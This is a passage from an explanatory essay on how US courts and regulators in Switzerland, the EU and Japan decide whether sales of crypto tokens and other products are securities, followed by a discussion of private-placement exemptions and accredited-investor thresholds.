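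Courts ask what a reasonable buyer would have understood the offer to be, rather than what the seller privately intended, and treat the seller's marketing as the main evidence. The Howey companies may honestly have believed that they were selling land, but the Supreme Court would not excuse a mistake about the law. In a 2009 case about annuities sold by a sham charity, some buyers may have wanted to give to charity, but the Ninth Circuit concentrated on what the seller had offered them.

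Courts can also infer a product's intended buyers from its design. In a 1983 speech, an SEC commissioner described a case in which a company had sold licences to distribute a product. Each licensee was allowed to do the selling himself and so, in theory, could profit from his own work. But most of the territories were far from the licensees' homes, the company stressed the tax advantages, and it mentioned no sales agent except itself. None of the fifty licensees had distribution experience. The court decided that the company had aimed the offer mainly at people who could not be expected to do the work, and that the licences were securities.

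Under this approach, a buyer cannot turn an ordinary product into a security by speculating in it. Theatre tickets, for example, do not become securities because one customer buys twenty to resell. A seller also cannot avoid the Act with a disclaimer that contradicts the rest of its pitch. In 2001 the First Circuit considered a website that called itself a game, where players used real money to buy shares in imaginary companies. The operator promised that one company's shares would rise by 10% a month. The trial judge thought people were paying for entertainment and dismissed the SEC's case. The appeals court reinstated it because players could reasonably have bought those shares for the promised profit.

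### Buying for use and profit at once

Many useful things can also make money for their owners. In a footnote to Forman, the Supreme Court acknowledged that deals offering both use and profit could raise difficult questions, but it did not resolve them.

The SEC had already suggested an answer for holiday flats in 1973. A developer may sell flats and offer to help owners let them without necessarily selling securities. It is selling securities if it emphasises the money buyers will make from its management, pools the rents, or requires owners to make their flats available for letting for part of the year. Suppose a couple buy a ski flat for $300,000, use it for two weeks a year and leave it in a rental pool for the rest. They receive a share of the whole building's rent, even in a month when nobody books their own flat. They want to ski, but their return depends on the manager, much as the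 orange growers' did. If they bought the same flat without the pool and found their own tenants, their return would depend on their own work as landlords.

A buyer's hope of reselling at a profit does not by itself make a purchase an investment. The Second Circuit held in 1976, relying mainly on Forman, that stock in a privately owned New York housing co-operative was not a security. Flats in private co-operatives can rise in value, unlike the shares in Co-op City, but the owners live in them, and much of any gain comes from the local property market.

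Courts tend to ask which purpose the offer mainly appeals to and whether the promised profit is substantial or incidental, but the cases set no percentage or formula. In Howey, the Supreme Court disregarded the land as incidental to the profits, and in Forman it disregarded possible profits as incidental to the housing. Both results seem right, but this approach helps much less when an offer's attractions are more evenly balanced.

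### Money at risk before the product exists

California's courts developed a test that does not require the buyer to want a profit. In *Silver Hills Country Club v. Sobieski* (1961), promoters sold memberships to help pay for turning a ranch into a country club, which they would own and run for profit. Members could use the club but had no claim on its income or assets, so under Forman's reasoning they were buying for use. The state's corporations commissioner ordered the promoters to stop selling memberships without a permit.

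The state's supreme court upheld the order. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that the promoters were raising "risk capital" to develop a business, rather than selling the use of existing facilities. Members would be able to golf and swim only if the business succeeded. Traynor thought the law should give people who risk their money a fair chance of getting what they paid for, whether or not that was a financial return.

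This test works well for the person who pays for a seat in a theatre that does not exist yet. She is a customer under Howey, but under Silver Hills she may be an investor if she buys before the theatre opens. Someone who buys the same seat after that is a customer. The test also fits Mahoney's agency argument, because the promoter is spending her money on a project she cannot control. But it could cover many ordinary sales, such as deposits on unbuilt houses and subscriptions to a new magazine, because those sellers also use customers' money before they deliver anything. A court applying the test has to ask how much of the business the buyers are financing and how likely they are to lose their money.

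Some other states have adopted versions of the test, but the Supreme Court has not. The residents in Forman asked it to drop the profit requirement and follow California. The Court declined, adding that they would have lost under California's test anyway. They had put very little at risk because they could leave and get their $450 a room back.

### Labels, loopholes and fair warning

Joiner and Forman show that courts will look past a label in either direction, since the "leases" sold in Joiner were investments and the "stock" in Forman was in effect a deposit on a flat. Names still carry some weight, because the Court accepted in Forman that words such as "stocks" and "bonds" may justifiably lead a buyer to assume that the securities laws protect her, particularly when the instrument has some of the usual features of a stock or bond. In 1985 it held that ordinary company shares are securities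 even when a buyer acquires a whole business, so courts need not separately examine the buyer's purpose in that case.

Because courts look at economic reality, sellers may not know in advance what the law requires. In Howey, the trial court and the appeals court both agreed with the company that it was selling land, yet its honest mistake was no defence. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, would have accepted the lower courts' conclusion. He said that "investment contract" was not a term of art and depended on the circumstances, and he saw no sign that Congress had meant to catch every innocent transaction because some promoters abused similar ones. The test for notes has attracted similar complaints. Four years after Reves, Cody (1994) was still asking, in *The Dysfunctional "Family Resemblance" Test*, when a mortgage note is a security.

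The sellers in Joiner argued that judges should read the Act narrowly because breaking it can be a crime. The Supreme Court answered that courts should give the words of even a criminal statute their ordinary meaning, and that prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the thing sold was a security. That burden of proof protects a defendant at trial but does little to help a seller decide whether to register.

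The best reply to the critics is that promoters design their products around fixed definitions. Congress had listed a "fractional undivided interest" in oil rights, meaning a percentage share of a whole lease. Joiner sold separate plots instead, and argued that by naming one form Congress had left out the other. If the Court had agreed, any oil promoter could have avoided the Act by dividing a lease into plots. The payphone company's fixed rate would have been another way to avoid it. The justices in Howey wanted a "flexible rather than a static principle" because they expected such schemes to keep changing.

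Specific guidance can reduce the uncertainty without making the list exhaustive. Developers of holiday flats can see fairly clearly from the SEC's conditions what to avoid, and the agency issued an interpretation for crypto tokens in 2026. A seller with an unfamiliar product can also describe its plans to the SEC's staff and ask for a "no-action letter", in which the staff state that they would not recommend enforcement on those facts. But the letter does not bind a court, and a disappointed buyer can still sue.

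## How do regulators apply the purpose test to crypto tokens?

A crypto token is a unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, so holders can transfer it to each other without a bank or registrar. Its creator decides what it does. Some tokens work as money, some are shares in digital form, and utility tokens give access to a service. From about 2017, start-ups sold tokens to the public in initial coin offerings (ICOs), often before they had built the service and while hinting that early buyers would make money. Buyers could often resell their tokens soon afterwards. One person could buy a token to use the service and another could buy the same token as an investment, which is the mixed case that the Supreme Court left open in Forman.

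Suppose a company plans an online service that renders animated films on rented computers. Before the service exists, the company sells the public one million transferable tokens at $10 each. Each token buys a fixed amount of computing time. On its website, the company gives a timetable for building the service and tells buyers that the tokens will gain value as film studios sign up. Two years later the service is running, and the company sells another million tokens at the same price, this time describing only what they can be used for. Regulators in Switzerland, the United States, the European Union and Japan would scrutinize the first sale more closely than the second, but for different reasons.

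### Switzerland: access and nothing else

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2018), published one of the earliest and plainest tests. It said it would assess ICOs by considering a token's economic function and whether holders could already transfer it. It divided tokens into payment tokens, which serve as money, asset tokens, which resemble shares, bonds or derivatives, and utility tokens. FINMA treats asset tokens as securities but not payment tokens, which are instead subject to its rules against money laundering.

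FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, exempts a utility token from securities law only if its sole purpose is to give digital access to an application or service and holders can already use it that way when it is issued. If the token works even partly as an investment, FINMA treats it as a security. This is stricter than the American approach to mixed purposes. In Forman, the US Supreme Court dismissed a housing cooperative's income from its shops as too small to matter, but FINMA's wording leaves no obvious room for incidental profit.

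FINMA also intended to apply the second condition narrowly. According to Mondaq's *Regulation of Swiss Initial Coin Offerings (ICOs)*, neither a proof of concept nor a test version on which the tokens do not yet work satisfies it. FINMA presumes that people who buy an unusable token are investing. The Swiss lawyers Favre, Hubli and Elsener (2018) describe the same presumption and add that rights to tokens that do not yet exist can also be securities. The presumption is sometimes wrong, because some early buyers just want the service. But it means the regulator does not have to guess buyers' motives, and it resembles Justice Traynor's reasoning about the unbuilt country club.

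The first sale of access credits is therefore a sale of securities in Switzerland on two separate grounds, since the service does not exist and the company is promoting the credits as an investment. Since 2020 the Swiss Financial Services Act has generally required a prospectus for public offers of securities, with exemptions for offers to professional clients, to fewer than 500 investors, or of up to 8 million francs in twelve months. Eight million francs has lately been worth roughly $10 million, so whether this company needs a prospectus could depend on the exchange rate.

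The second sale should pass, but leaving out any mention of profit does not guarantee this, because FINMA looks at the token's economic function. If most holders traded the credits and few used them to render films, the company would find it harder to show that the credits' sole purpose was access. The company can reduce that risk by submitting its plans to FINMA before the sale.

### Ripple and Terraform

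American regulators had no special rules for tokens in these years. In 2017 the SEC concluded that tokens issued by The DAO, an online investment vehicle, were investment contracts under Howey, and it then applied the same test mainly by suing issuers. Critics, including some SEC commissioners, called this "regulation by enforcement". This approach also left the hard questions to individual trial judges, and in July 2023 two judges in the same Manhattan court disagreed.

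The first case concerned Ripple Labs, which had sold a token called XRP. Judge Analisa Torres divided the sales by how Ripple had made them. Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP to institutions under written contracts. These buyers knew their money went to Ripple and had heard its plans to find new uses for the token, so she held that they had bought investment contracts. Ripple had sold about another $757 million on exchanges, which matched anonymous orders, so buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another holder. Many may have hoped for a profit, but Judge Torres thought they had no particular reason to expect it from Ripple's work, so she held that the exchange sales were not investment contracts.

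The result was odd because hedge funds, which could have demanded any document they wanted, got the protection of the Securities Act, while members of the public who bought the same token on an exchange did not. But Judge Torres was applying a purpose test, so she asked what each group understood itself to be paying for. The question of who most needs protection belongs to the exemptions.

Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff rejected her distinction between direct and exchange purchases in a case against Terraform Labs. Terraform had issued LUNA and TerraUSD, linked tokens whose collapse in May 2022 destroyed about $40 billion of market value. It asked him to dismiss the SEC's case, partly because many buyers had bought on exchanges, but he refused. The SEC alleged that Terraform had told the public that money from token sales would go back into the project and produce profits for all holders.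 Rakoff reasoned that someone who bought on an exchange could believe this as easily as someone who bought directly. In December 2023 he ruled that Terraform had sold securities, and a jury found it liable for fraud the following year.

Judge Rakoff's reasoning seems closer to Howey, where the Supreme Court looked at what the company had offered to everyone and disregarded the choices of individual buyers. People who buy ordinary shares on an exchange don't know who the seller is either, but they still depend on the company's managers. Terraform had also promoted its plans to ordinary buyers more directly than Ripple had. No appeals court resolved the disagreement in Ripple's case, because Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in 2025.

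### How a promise attaches to a token

The SEC gave its own answer on 17 March 2026 in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), issued jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives. The document explains to issuers how the SEC will apply the Howey test, including when it decides whom to sue. It does not replace Howey, which binds the agencies.

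The agencies sort tokens into five categories. Digital commodities draw their value from supply and demand and from the operation of a working crypto network; the sixteen main examples include Bitcoin, Ether and XRP. Digital collectibles include artworks, game items and "meme coins", whose appeal comes mostly from jokes and internet trends. Digital tools have practical uses, like tickets and memberships. Stablecoins, which aim to hold a steady value against something like the dollar, may or may not be securities, although a 2025 statute says that those from approved issuers are not. Digital securities are shares, bonds and similar instruments in token form, and remain securities.

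Tokens in the first three categories are not themselves securities, but an issuer may still have to register their sale because any of them can be sold under an investment contract, as the Howey company did with orange groves. The agencies list LBRY Credits, the token of a video-sharing network, as a digital commodity, although in 2022 the SEC won a case against the company behind them for selling them as unregistered securities. These positions are compatible because the category describes the credits themselves, while the court ruled on how the company had sold them.

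A token becomes subject to an investment contract when its issuer sells it by promising managerial work that buyers would reasonably expect to profit from. A promise of clerical upkeep is not enough. The promise must come from the issuer or someone acting for it, so a stranger's prediction on a forum counts only if the issuer authorised it or colluded in it. It must also reach buyers by the time of the sale, so promises an issuer first makes in June do not turn its May sales into sales of securities.

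The level of detail in an issuer's plans also matters. Buyers can reasonably rely on the issuer's work if it publishes milestones, a timetable, its staff and funding, and an explanation of how holders will profit. The agencies think such reliance is probably unreasonable when the issuer makes vague claims with no workable plan.

A founder who publishes a budget and a timetable is probably selling a security, but one who makes grand promises without explaining how they will be met may not be. This follows from Howey, because buyers cannot easily rely on work that nobody has described. If the vague founder is not selling a security, neither registration nor the securities fraud rules apply, and buyers have only the general law of fraud to protect them. Inexperienced buyers seem the most likely to believe vague promises. The agencies encourage issuers to set out their plans clearly and in detail,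 but issuers that do so are more likely to need a registration or an exemption.

Meme coins show another limit of the test. Almost everyone would call buying one speculation, but the securities laws do not apply if its creator promises no further work. The buyer's profit then depends on demand from other buyers, much as the profit on silver bars depends on the silver market.

### How the promise ends

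A share normally remains subject to the securities laws, but the SEC and CFTC accept that those laws can stop applying to a token when buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer's promised work to affect it.

This can happen because the issuer has finished the work, which the agencies judge by the issuer's own description. If the issuer promised to make its network "decentralised" and explained what it meant by that, it must meet its own definition, not the industry's. It can also happen because the issuer has failed, either by announcing clearly and widely that it is giving up or by letting so much time pass without any work that nobody could still expect it.

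Whether a project succeeds or fails, an issuer that sold tokens without registration or an exemption has still broken the Act, and one that lied to buyers may still be liable for fraud. Holders of an abandoned token may therefore have a claim over the issuer's earlier promises even though the token is no longer subject to an investment contract.

The same reasoning covers trading on exchanges. The investment contract passes from one holder to the next for as long as buyers would reasonably connect the issuer's promises with the token. The agencies therefore agree with Judge Torres that the token is separate from the contract, and with Judge Rakoff that someone who buys on an exchange can rely on the issuer. In a case like Ripple's, a court that followed the agencies would ask what exchange buyers had reason to expect from the company and give much less weight to the anonymity of the trades.

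Under this approach, the first sale of access credits is an investment contract because the company has published a timetable for its work and told buyers how that work will raise the credits' value. The company must register the sale or find an exemption. The sale would just fit under Rule 504's ceiling, but state officials may then want to review the offering.

By the second sale, the credits look like digital tools. The company's earlier promises still matter, though, because the new credits are identical to the old ones. If it promised only to build the service, it has done so and should announce that publicly. If it also promised to recruit fifty studios and has recruited six, new buyers might reasonably expect it to keep recruiting. The second sale could then be another sale of securities, even though the new advertisements never mention profit.

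The company could reduce the risk that its credits are treated as securities by selling them at a fixed price. In 2019 the SEC's staff gave a no-action letter to TurnKey Jet, an air charter firm that planned to sell tokens at $1, each good for a dollar's worth of flights. TurnKey's platform would be working before the first sale, and the firm would not use the proceeds to build it. While the rendering company sells as many credits as anyone wants at $10, nobody will pay a holder $11 for one, so buyers can expect little profit. If it caps the number at a million, the resale price can rise above $10.

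### A proposed exemption for token sales

In August 2026 the SEC proposed an easier route for issuers whose tokens do start out under an investment contract. *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) would create two exemptions. The first would let a start-up raise up to $5 million over four years after giving buyers a written account of the project. The second would let a larger issuer raise up to $75 million every twelve months, but the issuer would also have to provide financial statements and report regularly after the sale. The second exemption also has a lower tier of $20 million a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). The rules against fraud would apply to both exemptions.

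The exemptions would cover only investment contracts for a token that is not itself a security, with nothing else attached. An issuer could not use them to sell a token and a share as a package. Courts would still use the Howey test to decide whether there was an investment contract.

The SEC's main argument for new rules is that the existing exemptions fit tokens badly. Some admit only accredited investors or limit resale, for a year in the case of crowdfunding. Those limits may suit company shares, whose value doesn't depend on how many people hold them. But a network's token usually becomes more useful as more people hold it, so restrictions that protect investors can also make their tokens less useful. The existing disclosure forms also require some information that token buyers may not need and omit some that they do. The SEC also worries that issuers will move their sales abroad. The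 argument about wide ownership is a good one, but wide ownership also exposes more people to losses.

The proposal would also let an issuer certify to the SEC that it had completed or permanently stopped its essential managerial work, under a provision the law firm Paul Hastings (2026) identifies as Rule 400. If the issuer met the other conditions, the SEC would no longer treat the token as subject to an investment contract. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) adds that the SEC could challenge the certificate. Issuers would gain a definite date for this change in status, which the March interpretation does not give them. But the issuer would be judging its own performance, and could use the procedure even if it had given up on the project.

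States would mostly lose the power to require registration of these offerings but could still pursue fraud. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that the SEC would do this by defining "qualified purchaser" according to the exemption the issuer uses, rather than the type of buyer, as the term suggests. Issuers that fall outside the federal Act would not get the same relief. If the rendering company sold credits for a service it had not yet built, without mentioning profit, it might have no investment contract under Howey and so not need the new exemption. Federal law would then not stop a state such as California, whose test is whether buyers are supplying risk capital, from requiring registration.

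The first sale of credits, at $10 million, exceeds the limit of the start-up exemption but fits within the lower tier of the larger one. The SEC took comments on the proposal until 20 October 2026 and can change it before adopting it.

### The vote on the CLARITY Act

Congress could have written rules of this kind into law. The House of Representatives passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act in 2025 to divide authority over crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. A Senate motion to take up the bill needed 60 votes and failed 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026. *The CLARITY Act Stalls in the Senate* (Ullman and Wastler, 2026) attributes the failure to disputes over ethics rules and over interest-like payments on stablecoins. Neither dispute was about how to tell an investment from a purchase for use.

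The vote was procedural, so the bill is still formally pending, as EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported in October. In early November, *SEC's 'Innovation Exemption' Isn't A Substitute For Legislation* (Lemmers, 2026) said its progress had stalled. In the US, the distinction between tokens and securities therefore still depends on Howey and the SEC's reading of it. Ullman and Wastler point out that courts and later administrations can undo agency rules more easily than a statute. A company planning two sales two years apart could therefore face different rules for the second.

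The SEC has continued without Congress. Two days after the vote, it issued a five-year exemption for trading tokenised shares of listed companies, according to CoinGape's *CLARITY Act Failure Hands Coinbase a Stablecoin Reward Edge, Bitwise CIO Says*, which relays a client memo by a crypto fund manager's investment chief. Those tokens are already securities, so the exemption does not change the purpose test. The memo also describes SEC guidance that an issuer can announce buybacks of a working network's token without turning it into a security. If the memo is accurate, the guidance is generous to issuers, because a buyback uses the issuer's money to support the token's price.

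### The European white paper

Under the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), anyone offering most kinds of crypto token to the public must publish a white paper, whether or not anybody is buying the token as an investment. The rule has applied since 30 December 2024. Stablecoins have stricter rules of their own, and a token that amounts to a share, bond or other financial instrument falls under ordinary securities law instead.

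The white paper is similar to a prospectus but shorter. It describes the issuer, the project, the rights attached to the token, the technology and the risks. It must warn that the token may lose all its value, and it may not make any other claim about future value. The seller sends it to a national regulator at least twenty working days before publishing it, and the regulator does not approve it in advance. Holders can sue over misleading or incomplete information, but they must show that they relied on it, whereas buyers suing under section 11 of the Securities Act usually need not. Retail buyers can also generally cancel their purchase within fourteen days if the token is not yet trading.

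Under MiCA, a token's purpose can exempt its seller from the white paper requirement. The exemption covers utility tokens that give access to a good or service that already exists or is in operation. MiCA also exempts offers of up to €1 million in twelve months, offers to fewer than 150 people in each member state, and offers solely to qualified investors, provided that only such investors can hold the token. The last condition stops professionals from passing the tokens straight on to the public. None of these exemptions applies if the seller announces that it intends to have the token traded on a platform.

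The rendering company needs a white paper for its first sale, because the service does not exist and $10 million is far above the size limit. It would need one even if it removed its claims about rising value. It cannot make those claims in the white paper, and its advertising must be consistent with that document. It must also close the offer within twelve months of publishing the white paper, even if building the service takes two years. It can make the second sale without a white paper, as long as it does not announce plans to list the credits.

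### Japan and the use of the money

In an April 2025 discussion paper, Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) suggested a different dividing line, between tokens that an issuer sells to raise money for a project or business and all other tokens, including Bitcoin and Ether. Issuers in the first group know things that buyers don't, such as how they will spend the money and how the work is going, so the FSA thought they should have to disclose this information. Many tokens in the second group have no issuer to write a document, so the FSA suggested that exchanges supply information instead.

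The FSA looked at the seller's purpose, asking what the money was for, whereas American courts ask mainly what a buyer would reasonably expect to gain. The FSA's test fits Mahoney's argument about promoters well, and it covers a buyer who finances the project, whether she hopes for a profit or for computing time.

Since 2020, Japan has generally regulated tokens that pay holders a share of business profits under the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, its main securities statute. Other crypto-assets stayed under the Payment Services Act, which regulates the exchanges. Issuers of these other crypto-assets usually sell to the public through a registered exchange, which examines the project and publishes information about it. In December 2025 an official working group recommended moving crypto-assets in general into the securities statute and requiring issuers that raise money from the public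 to disclose information, and the government prepared legislation for 2026.

The first sale of credits is clearly fundraising in the FSA's sense. The second is harder to classify because the company is now selling something that works, but it also receives $10 million before rendering most of the films and could spend that money on expansion. A gift-card seller is in much the same position. Dropping the talk of profit helps little in classifying the second sale, because the FSA's distinction does not depend on such talk.

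### Changing one fact at a time

By the second sale, the service works and the company has stopped talking about profit. Considering each change on its own gives two more cases, and the four systems differ most on these. The Japanese row is based on the FSA's 2025 proposal.

| | Unbuilt, with profit talk | Unbuilt, no profit talk | Working, with profit talk | Working, no profit talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
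| Switzerland | Security | Security | Probably a security | Not a security if access is the sole purpose |
| United States | Investment contract if the company promises specific work | Probably outside the federal Act, though state law may apply | Investment contract if the company promises further work that would raise the value | Outside the Act once the company has kept its earlier promises |
| European Union | White paper | White paper | Probably no white paper, unless the company plans a listing | No white paper, unless the company plans a listing |
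| Japan | Issuer discloses | Issuer discloses | Unclear | Unclear |

An animator who pays $10 for an unbuilt service just to render a film may lose her money if the company fails. Three of the systems would generally require the company to tell her something about the project before she pays. American federal securities law probably would not, because she isn't hoping for a profit. That is defensible if consumer law protects people who pay in advance, as it tries to do for concert tickets and furniture. But consumer law mostly helps her after something has gone wrong, when the company may already have spent the money.

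A company can also change its wording more easily than it can build a service. Under the American test, its lawyers can quickly delete the timetable and the remarks about value, yet buyers who have followed other tokens may still expect the price to rise. The Swiss and European tests are harder to satisfy by changing the wording alone, but a company can try to avoid them by launching a small, slow version of the service just before the sale. FINMA rules out test versions on which the tokens do not work. A service that renders one short film a day on three computers does work, so a regulator would have to decide whether it was the service the company had sold.

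## When can an offering skip the prospectus because its buyers are professionals?

A seller whose product is a security can still avoid a prospectus by limiting who buys it. In 2022, American issuers raised about $3.7 trillion in exempt offerings and about $1 trillion in registered ones, according to Financial Planning's *Once-exclusive 'accredited investor' tag on track to apply to half*. The rules for most sales to professionals grew out of a 1953 ruling about a company that sold shares to its own staff.

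### Shares for a chow loading foreman

The Supreme Court case *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Ralston Purina Co* (1953) concerned a maker of animal feed and cereal with about 7,000 employees. Between 1947 and 1951, the company sold employees nearly $2 million of shares without registration. It said the offers were private because it made them only to "key employees" who asked about shares unprompted. But it used that term loosely, to cover people who were ambitious, sympathetic to management and likely to be promoted. In 1949 alone, 414 employees bought shares. The buyers included a stenographer, an electrician, a copywriter and a chow loading foreman, and the lowest-paid buyer in 1950 earned roughly $2,400 a year.

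The lower courts sided with the company because it had chosen these people for a sensible reason, to spread ownership among the staff. The Supreme Court thought the reason was irrelevant. Congress had exempted private sales because it saw no practical need for the Act there, so the exemption should depend on whether the buyers needed the Act's protection. An offering is private if the buyers can "fend for themselves". The company's senior executives might have qualified, because their jobs gave them the kind of information that a registration statement contains. Ralston Purina had not shown that the foreman had any such information. The Court also noted that an employer has obvious ways to pressure its staff.

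The SEC had also asked the Court to rule that an offer to a large number of people is always public. The Court refused to add a limit that Congress had not written, and cited an English judge's remark that "the public" could mean anything from two people to infinity. The SEC could still use numbers to decide which offerings to investigate. The Court helped the agency more by putting the burden of proof on the issuer, so a company that, like Ralston Purina, keeps no record of whom it approached will struggle to defend itself.

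The opinion does not separate access to information from the skill to evaluate it, though a buyer may have only one of them. A payroll clerk may see the company's accounts every month without being able to judge what the shares are worth, while a fund manager could judge this easily, but only if the company lets her see the accounts. In 1977 the Fifth Circuit held that skill cannot replace access, because an expert cannot use her skill without accurate information.

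A company can prove what documents it gave its buyers much more easily than what they understood. The SEC's *Private Placements* warns that an offer to even one unsuitable person may put the whole offering in breach of the Act, and every buyer may then have a claim to a refund.

The SEC has since adopted Rule 701, which lets private companies issue shares to employees as part of their pay without registration. A company that issues more than $10 million in a year must still give those employees financial statements and a description of the risks.

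### Regulation D

In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D to give issuers more certainty. Rule 506(b) is a "safe harbour", meaning that an issuer that meets its conditions can be sure its sale counts as private. The issuer can raise any amount. It need not give accredited investors any particular document, on the assumption that they can ask for what they need. It may also sell to up to 35 other buyers, but they must be financially sophisticated, alone or with an adviser, and the issuer must give them financial statements of roughly the standard that Regulation A requires (SEC chart reproduced in Securities Lawyer 101, 2023). Many issuers sell only to accredited investors, because they would have to prepare these documents for even one other buyer.

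An issuer using Rule 506(b) may not advertise. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) bans newspaper and broadcast advertisements, and seminars whose audience came in response to one. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep salesmen from reaching people who might exaggerate their wealth to get in than as protection for people who could not buy the shares anyway. It sometimes has odd results. In January 2011 Goldman Sachs was offering its wealthy clients a stake in Facebook, then a private company, but press coverage was so heavy that the bank withdrew the offer from American clients and sold only abroad.

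Congress told the SEC in 2012 to lift the advertising ban for offerings sold only to accredited investors. Under the resulting Rule 506(c), an issuer may advertise to anyone, but it must take reasonable steps to verify that every buyer is accredited. According to SEC staff answers that PwC reproduces, this duty is separate from the requirement that the buyers be accredited. An issuer that checks nobody therefore loses the exemption even if every buyer was accredited, while one that checks carefully keeps it even if one buyer deceives it.

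Checking that a buyer was accredited usually meant collecting tax returns, bank statements or a letter from the buyer's lawyer or broker. Many buyers dislike handing these over, which is probably one reason why, as Mondaq reports, companies raise far more under Rule 506(b) than under Rule 506(c). In March 2025 the SEC's staff approved an easier method in a letter to a law firm. According to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, the method requires an individual to invest at least $200,000 and a company at least $1 million. The buyer must also state in writing that it is accredited and that nobody else financed the minimum investment for this purpose, and the issuer must know of nothing that contradicts either statement. Proskauer points out that the letter, like other staff letters, does not bind a court.

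A large investment is decent evidence that the investor is wealthy. But this method doesn't help an accredited investor who wants to risk only $25,000, and it gives issuers a reason to demand larger investments. Someone whose net worth is just over the $1 million threshold would have to put about a fifth of it into one company.

In 1990, the SEC adopted a separate exemption for large institutions, Rule 144A. The buyer must generally own or manage at least $100 million of securities issued by companies outside its own group, though a securities dealer needs only $10 million. Individuals don't qualify, regardless of wealth. The rule covers only resales, so a company that wants to use it first sells its bonds to an investment bank as a private placement. The bank immediately resells them to institutions, which may then trade them with each other.

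If the company does not publish regular reports, it must agree to give buyers a short description of its business and recent accounts on request. In large bond issues, the institutions normally get much more, in an offering document much like a prospectus. The unravelling argument predicts this for professional buyers.

### Who counts as accredited

Individuals usually qualify as accredited by having a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, or by having earned above $200,000 ($300,000 for a couple) in each of the last two years and expecting that income to continue. Since 2020, they can also qualify with certain professional licences. The issuer's directors and executive officers count as accredited too, which follows directly from Ralston Purina.

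The SEC set the money thresholds in the early 1980s and has never adjusted them for inflation. In the *Review of the "Accredited Investor" Definition under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2023), SEC staff estimated that 1.51 million households (1.8% of the total) met the thresholds in 1983 and 24.3 million (18.5%) met them in 2022, according to Cooley PubCo (2023). If the SEC had indexed the thresholds, someone would have needed about $3 million of net worth or $607,000 of income to qualify in 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *Private securities investor threshold needs a rethink, warns advisor*. The staff expected roughly 30% of households to qualify by 2032. The Commission took no position on the report.

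Household figures overstate how many people qualify, because they can combine the wages of several people who would each fall short. In *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, SEC staff Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025) surveyed individuals instead. They put questions modelled on the legal criteria to a nationally representative panel, of whom 6,392 gave complete answers, and found that 12.6% qualified. Net worth was by far the most common route, at 9.7%, while 2.8% qualified on their own income and 2.8% on joint income.

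Another 1.7% claimed a professional licence, which would mean several million people. The industry has only about a million registered representatives and advisers, so some respondents must have misunderstood the question.

### Wealth and knowledge

The survey bears on both of the SEC's reasons for exempting sales to accredited investors, their sophistication and their ability to absorb losses.

Carman and colleagues gave respondents eleven true-or-false statements about mutual funds, such as whether it is possible to lose money in one. Accredited investors got 5.9 right on average, other investors 3.7, and people with no investments 2.3. On three questions about probability, accredited investors averaged 1.6 right and other investors 1.4. All the differences were statistically significant, so a regulator can infer something about people's knowledge from their wealth. But scores varied widely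 within each group. If they roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-accredited investor would outscore a randomly chosen accredited one on the mutual-fund questions about three times in ten.

The average accredited investor also got only a little over half of those questions right, and mutual funds are much simpler than shares in a start-up that publishes nothing. About a third had no bachelor's degree, and fewer than half used a professional for investment decisions. Among accredited investors, 16.6% said someone had persuaded them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return, compared with 10.1% of other investors. The question was meant to detect fraud without using the word, but some people may have been thinking of an ordinary savings certificate. Accredited investors may also have said yes more often simply because richer people attract more swindlers.

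Retirement savings have weakened the case that accredited investors can absorb losses. When the SEC wrote the thresholds, many workers expected an employer pension, which did not count towards their net worth. Now many have their own retirement accounts, which do count. A retired teacher with $1.1 million in such an account and no other savings is accredited, although she has to live on that money for the rest of her life, while a 28-year-old accountant who audits start-ups for $95,000 a year is not. Carman and colleagues estimate that excluding retirement accounts would reduce the share of people who qualify from 12.6% to 9.4%.

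The law firm Dorsey (2023) read the staff's 2023 report as casting doubt on whether the thresholds measure either sophistication or the ability to bear losses. The staff did not recommend a change, and those who want one disagree about its direction. According to Free Writings & Perspectives (2023), state securities regulators want to narrow the definition, while participants in the SEC's annual small business forum want to add other measures of sophistication.

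### Passing an exam instead

The forum's participants repeated their request in 2026, and the SEC (2026) published it with a response. Free Writings & Perspectives reports that the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, has told staff to discuss an accredited-investor examination with FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. According to Mondaq, the House of Representatives voted 302 to 123 in December 2025 for a bill that would let people qualify through education, professional credentials and experience as well as wealth. The SEC also planned to propose changes to the definition in the autumn of 2026. In *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda*, Cleary Gottlieb doubts that the agency can produce everything on its list by then.

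An exam would measure knowledge directly. It would admit the young accountant and end the awkward implication that an heir is better qualified to buy a start-up's shares than an engineer who understands its product. It would also help companies in places where few people are wealthy.

But passing an exam does not make an investor able to afford a loss. It also does not give her access to information, which was half of what the Supreme Court wanted in 1953. A pension fund that may invest $20 million can insist on seeing a company's contracts, but the company can ignore the same request from a graduate with $5,000 and an exam certificate. She would know enough to refuse to invest, which gives her some protection, though people who have just passed an exam may not be especially cautious buyers.

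These objections count against replacing the wealth test entirely with an exam, but much less against an exam combined with a limit on how much each person may invest. Wealthy people could also be required to pass an exam, but that would shrink the pool of buyers, and nobody raising money is asking for it. Proskauer notes that while the SEC considers letting more people in, a 2026 answer from its staff appears to tighten the checks on whether buyers qualify.

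### Smaller offerings that anyone may join

Exemptions based on an offering's size let ordinary people buy, and control their losses in other ways. The simplest is Rule 504, which requires no particular federal disclosure document. CustomsMobile's *Exemption for limited offerings and sales of securities not exceeding $10,000,000* lists the companies that cannot use it, including those that already file regular reports and start-ups whose only plan is to merge with an unidentified business.

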